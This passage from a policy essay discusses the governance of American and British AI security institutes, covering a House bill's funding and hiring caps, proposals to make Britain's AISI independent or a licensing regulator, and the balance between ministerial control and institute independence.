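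The committee was unanimous on the bill but disagreed about its funding. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him admitting that it was "not possible right now" to know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

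Transformer attributes this to a House rule that stops such bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre. It also reported that the rule had stopped the amendments before they were formally introduced, but the committee's own record lists them as offered and withdrawn. Either way, the $20 million was the most the rules allowed, so it is poor evidence of what Congress thinks the centre needs.

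The dispute over staff concerns only a cap on special hires. The bill would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's, and sets no limit on ordinary staff. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it too, because the right number was not yet clear. The cap could still matter a great deal, since the people hardest to attract at normal government pay are often the specialists who can design new tests.

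The larger draft is less likely to pass. It would override many state AI laws, for three years according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Transformer judged in the summer that this provision had all but ended the draft's chances in the present Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

Even the small bill has little time to pass. WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists government funding, defence and several expiring programmes as business for the end of the year, with limited time for debate. Supporters could try to attach the bill to the defence legislation, as Congress did with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the bill would amend.

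The Obernolte bill would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study moving the centre out of NIST. Transformer's sources mentioned the departments of Energy, War and State as possible homes, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with testing for safety. Energy has supercomputers and national security experience. But moving to a security department could make it harder to publish, and any move would interrupt the small staff's work.

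On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone furthest, proposing a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department would have a cabinet seat and far more influence than a centre inside NIST, but the president would choose its head.

### Should AISI become a regulator?

The British debate mixes two questions: whether AISI should have its own legal existence, and whether it should have power over companies. An institute could have either without the other.

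In a 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute proposed making AISI legally independent without giving it regulatory powers. AISI would become an arm's-length body, meaning a public body outside a ministry's day-to-day control, with "operational freedom and limited political control". It would develop tests and standards and support assessments by others, but would not license models or punish companies. The Tony Blair Institute argued that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's position as a trusted technical body and its productive relationship with industry.

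The paper also cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier advisory body on data and AI, as a warning. The government had planned to make the centre independent but never did. According to the paper, this made the centre less effective, though the paper does not measure the effect. It suggests the National Data Guardian as a better model. The Guardian issues guidance on health data and is independent of the health department by law, while a separate body, the Information Commissioner's Office, has the power to enforce the rules.

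ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, goes much further. AISI would become an independent regulator with three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.
- Data centres would need one if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
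- Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need one too, with automatic approval if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

A board could order a model to be shut down, and the law would ban certain AI abilities outright, including the ability to improve other AI systems.

Licensing would probably change AISI's research. A data centre running at ControlAI's limit would need more than three years to perform the 10²⁵ calculations that trigger a training licence. The rule would therefore cover many data centres that could not quickly train a licensed model, and someone would have to process their applications. Companies would press for quick decisions on those applications, while nobody would be pressing for studies of unknown risks. American drug reviewers faced similar pressure from deadlines.

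The argument about trust was stronger in 2024. Anthropic released a model in September 2026 without sending it to AISI first, so a good relationship did not guarantee access. Drug companies give regulators confidential data because they cannot sell their products otherwise. But Britain is a much smaller market than the United States, so a company might delay a product there rather than accept a strict licence. The European AI Office's experience should eventually show whether companies share less with a body that can fine them.

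Ministers have moved slowly on the binding rules for the most powerful models that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney complained that the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation, and called for AISI to have a legal basis and regulatory powers. When a member of the House of Lords asked a month later whether AISI would get binding functions, Baroness Lloyd repeated the government's view that regulation belongs mostly at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. She left room for special treatment of the few most advanced systems but did not promise any.

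A narrower law could give AISI a right to test powerful models before release and leave enforcement to another body, much as the law does with health data. AISI would no longer depend on companies' goodwill, and its scientists would not have to run a licensing office. This might not satisfy campaigners who want the law to include a power to stop dangerous models. It would also require an enforcement body willing to act on AISI's findings, which Britain does not yet have for frontier models.

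### The case for ministerial control

Choosing which risks to study is partly a political decision. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help a fraudster or a terrorist, but they have no special authority to decide how much public money to spend on each danger. Voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike, but not the director of an independent institute.

Specialists at an independent institute may keep working on the problems they find most interesting or most useful for their careers, and an institute whose staff come from a few companies may adopt those companies' assumptions. A minister can bring in people with a different view. Ministers can also act quickly, as when Britain set up its institute within a few months in 2023.

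Some of the American centre's supporters value continuity more. MeriTalk quotes Obernolte as saying it would be "unhealthy" for each new administration to start a new agency, and he wants a law to give the centre a long-term mission. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supported a legal basis but wanted the centre to concentrate on standards, which he considers NIST's strength. A law can therefore make an institute permanent while still letting a government narrow its work.

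Ministerial control may not protect an institute from capture by companies, because a minister who wants investment may have more reason than a scientist to avoid upsetting a company that is about to build a data centre.

A reasonable division would let ministers set the total budget and broad priorities, and let the institute choose its methods and interpret its results. Ministers could also order a particular study, but only in a published letter. Britain already has a similar procedure for public spending. A senior official who thinks a project is poor value can ask the minister for a written direction, which the government normally publishes.

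Ministers can easily abuse a rule that lets them set an institute's priorities but not change its findings, because they can stop research before it begins if they expect an unwelcome result. Publishing the order to stop would not prevent this, but Parliament would learn which subject ministers had dropped and when, and other researchers could then take it up. Those researchers would need their own funding and, to study an unreleased model, the company's permission.
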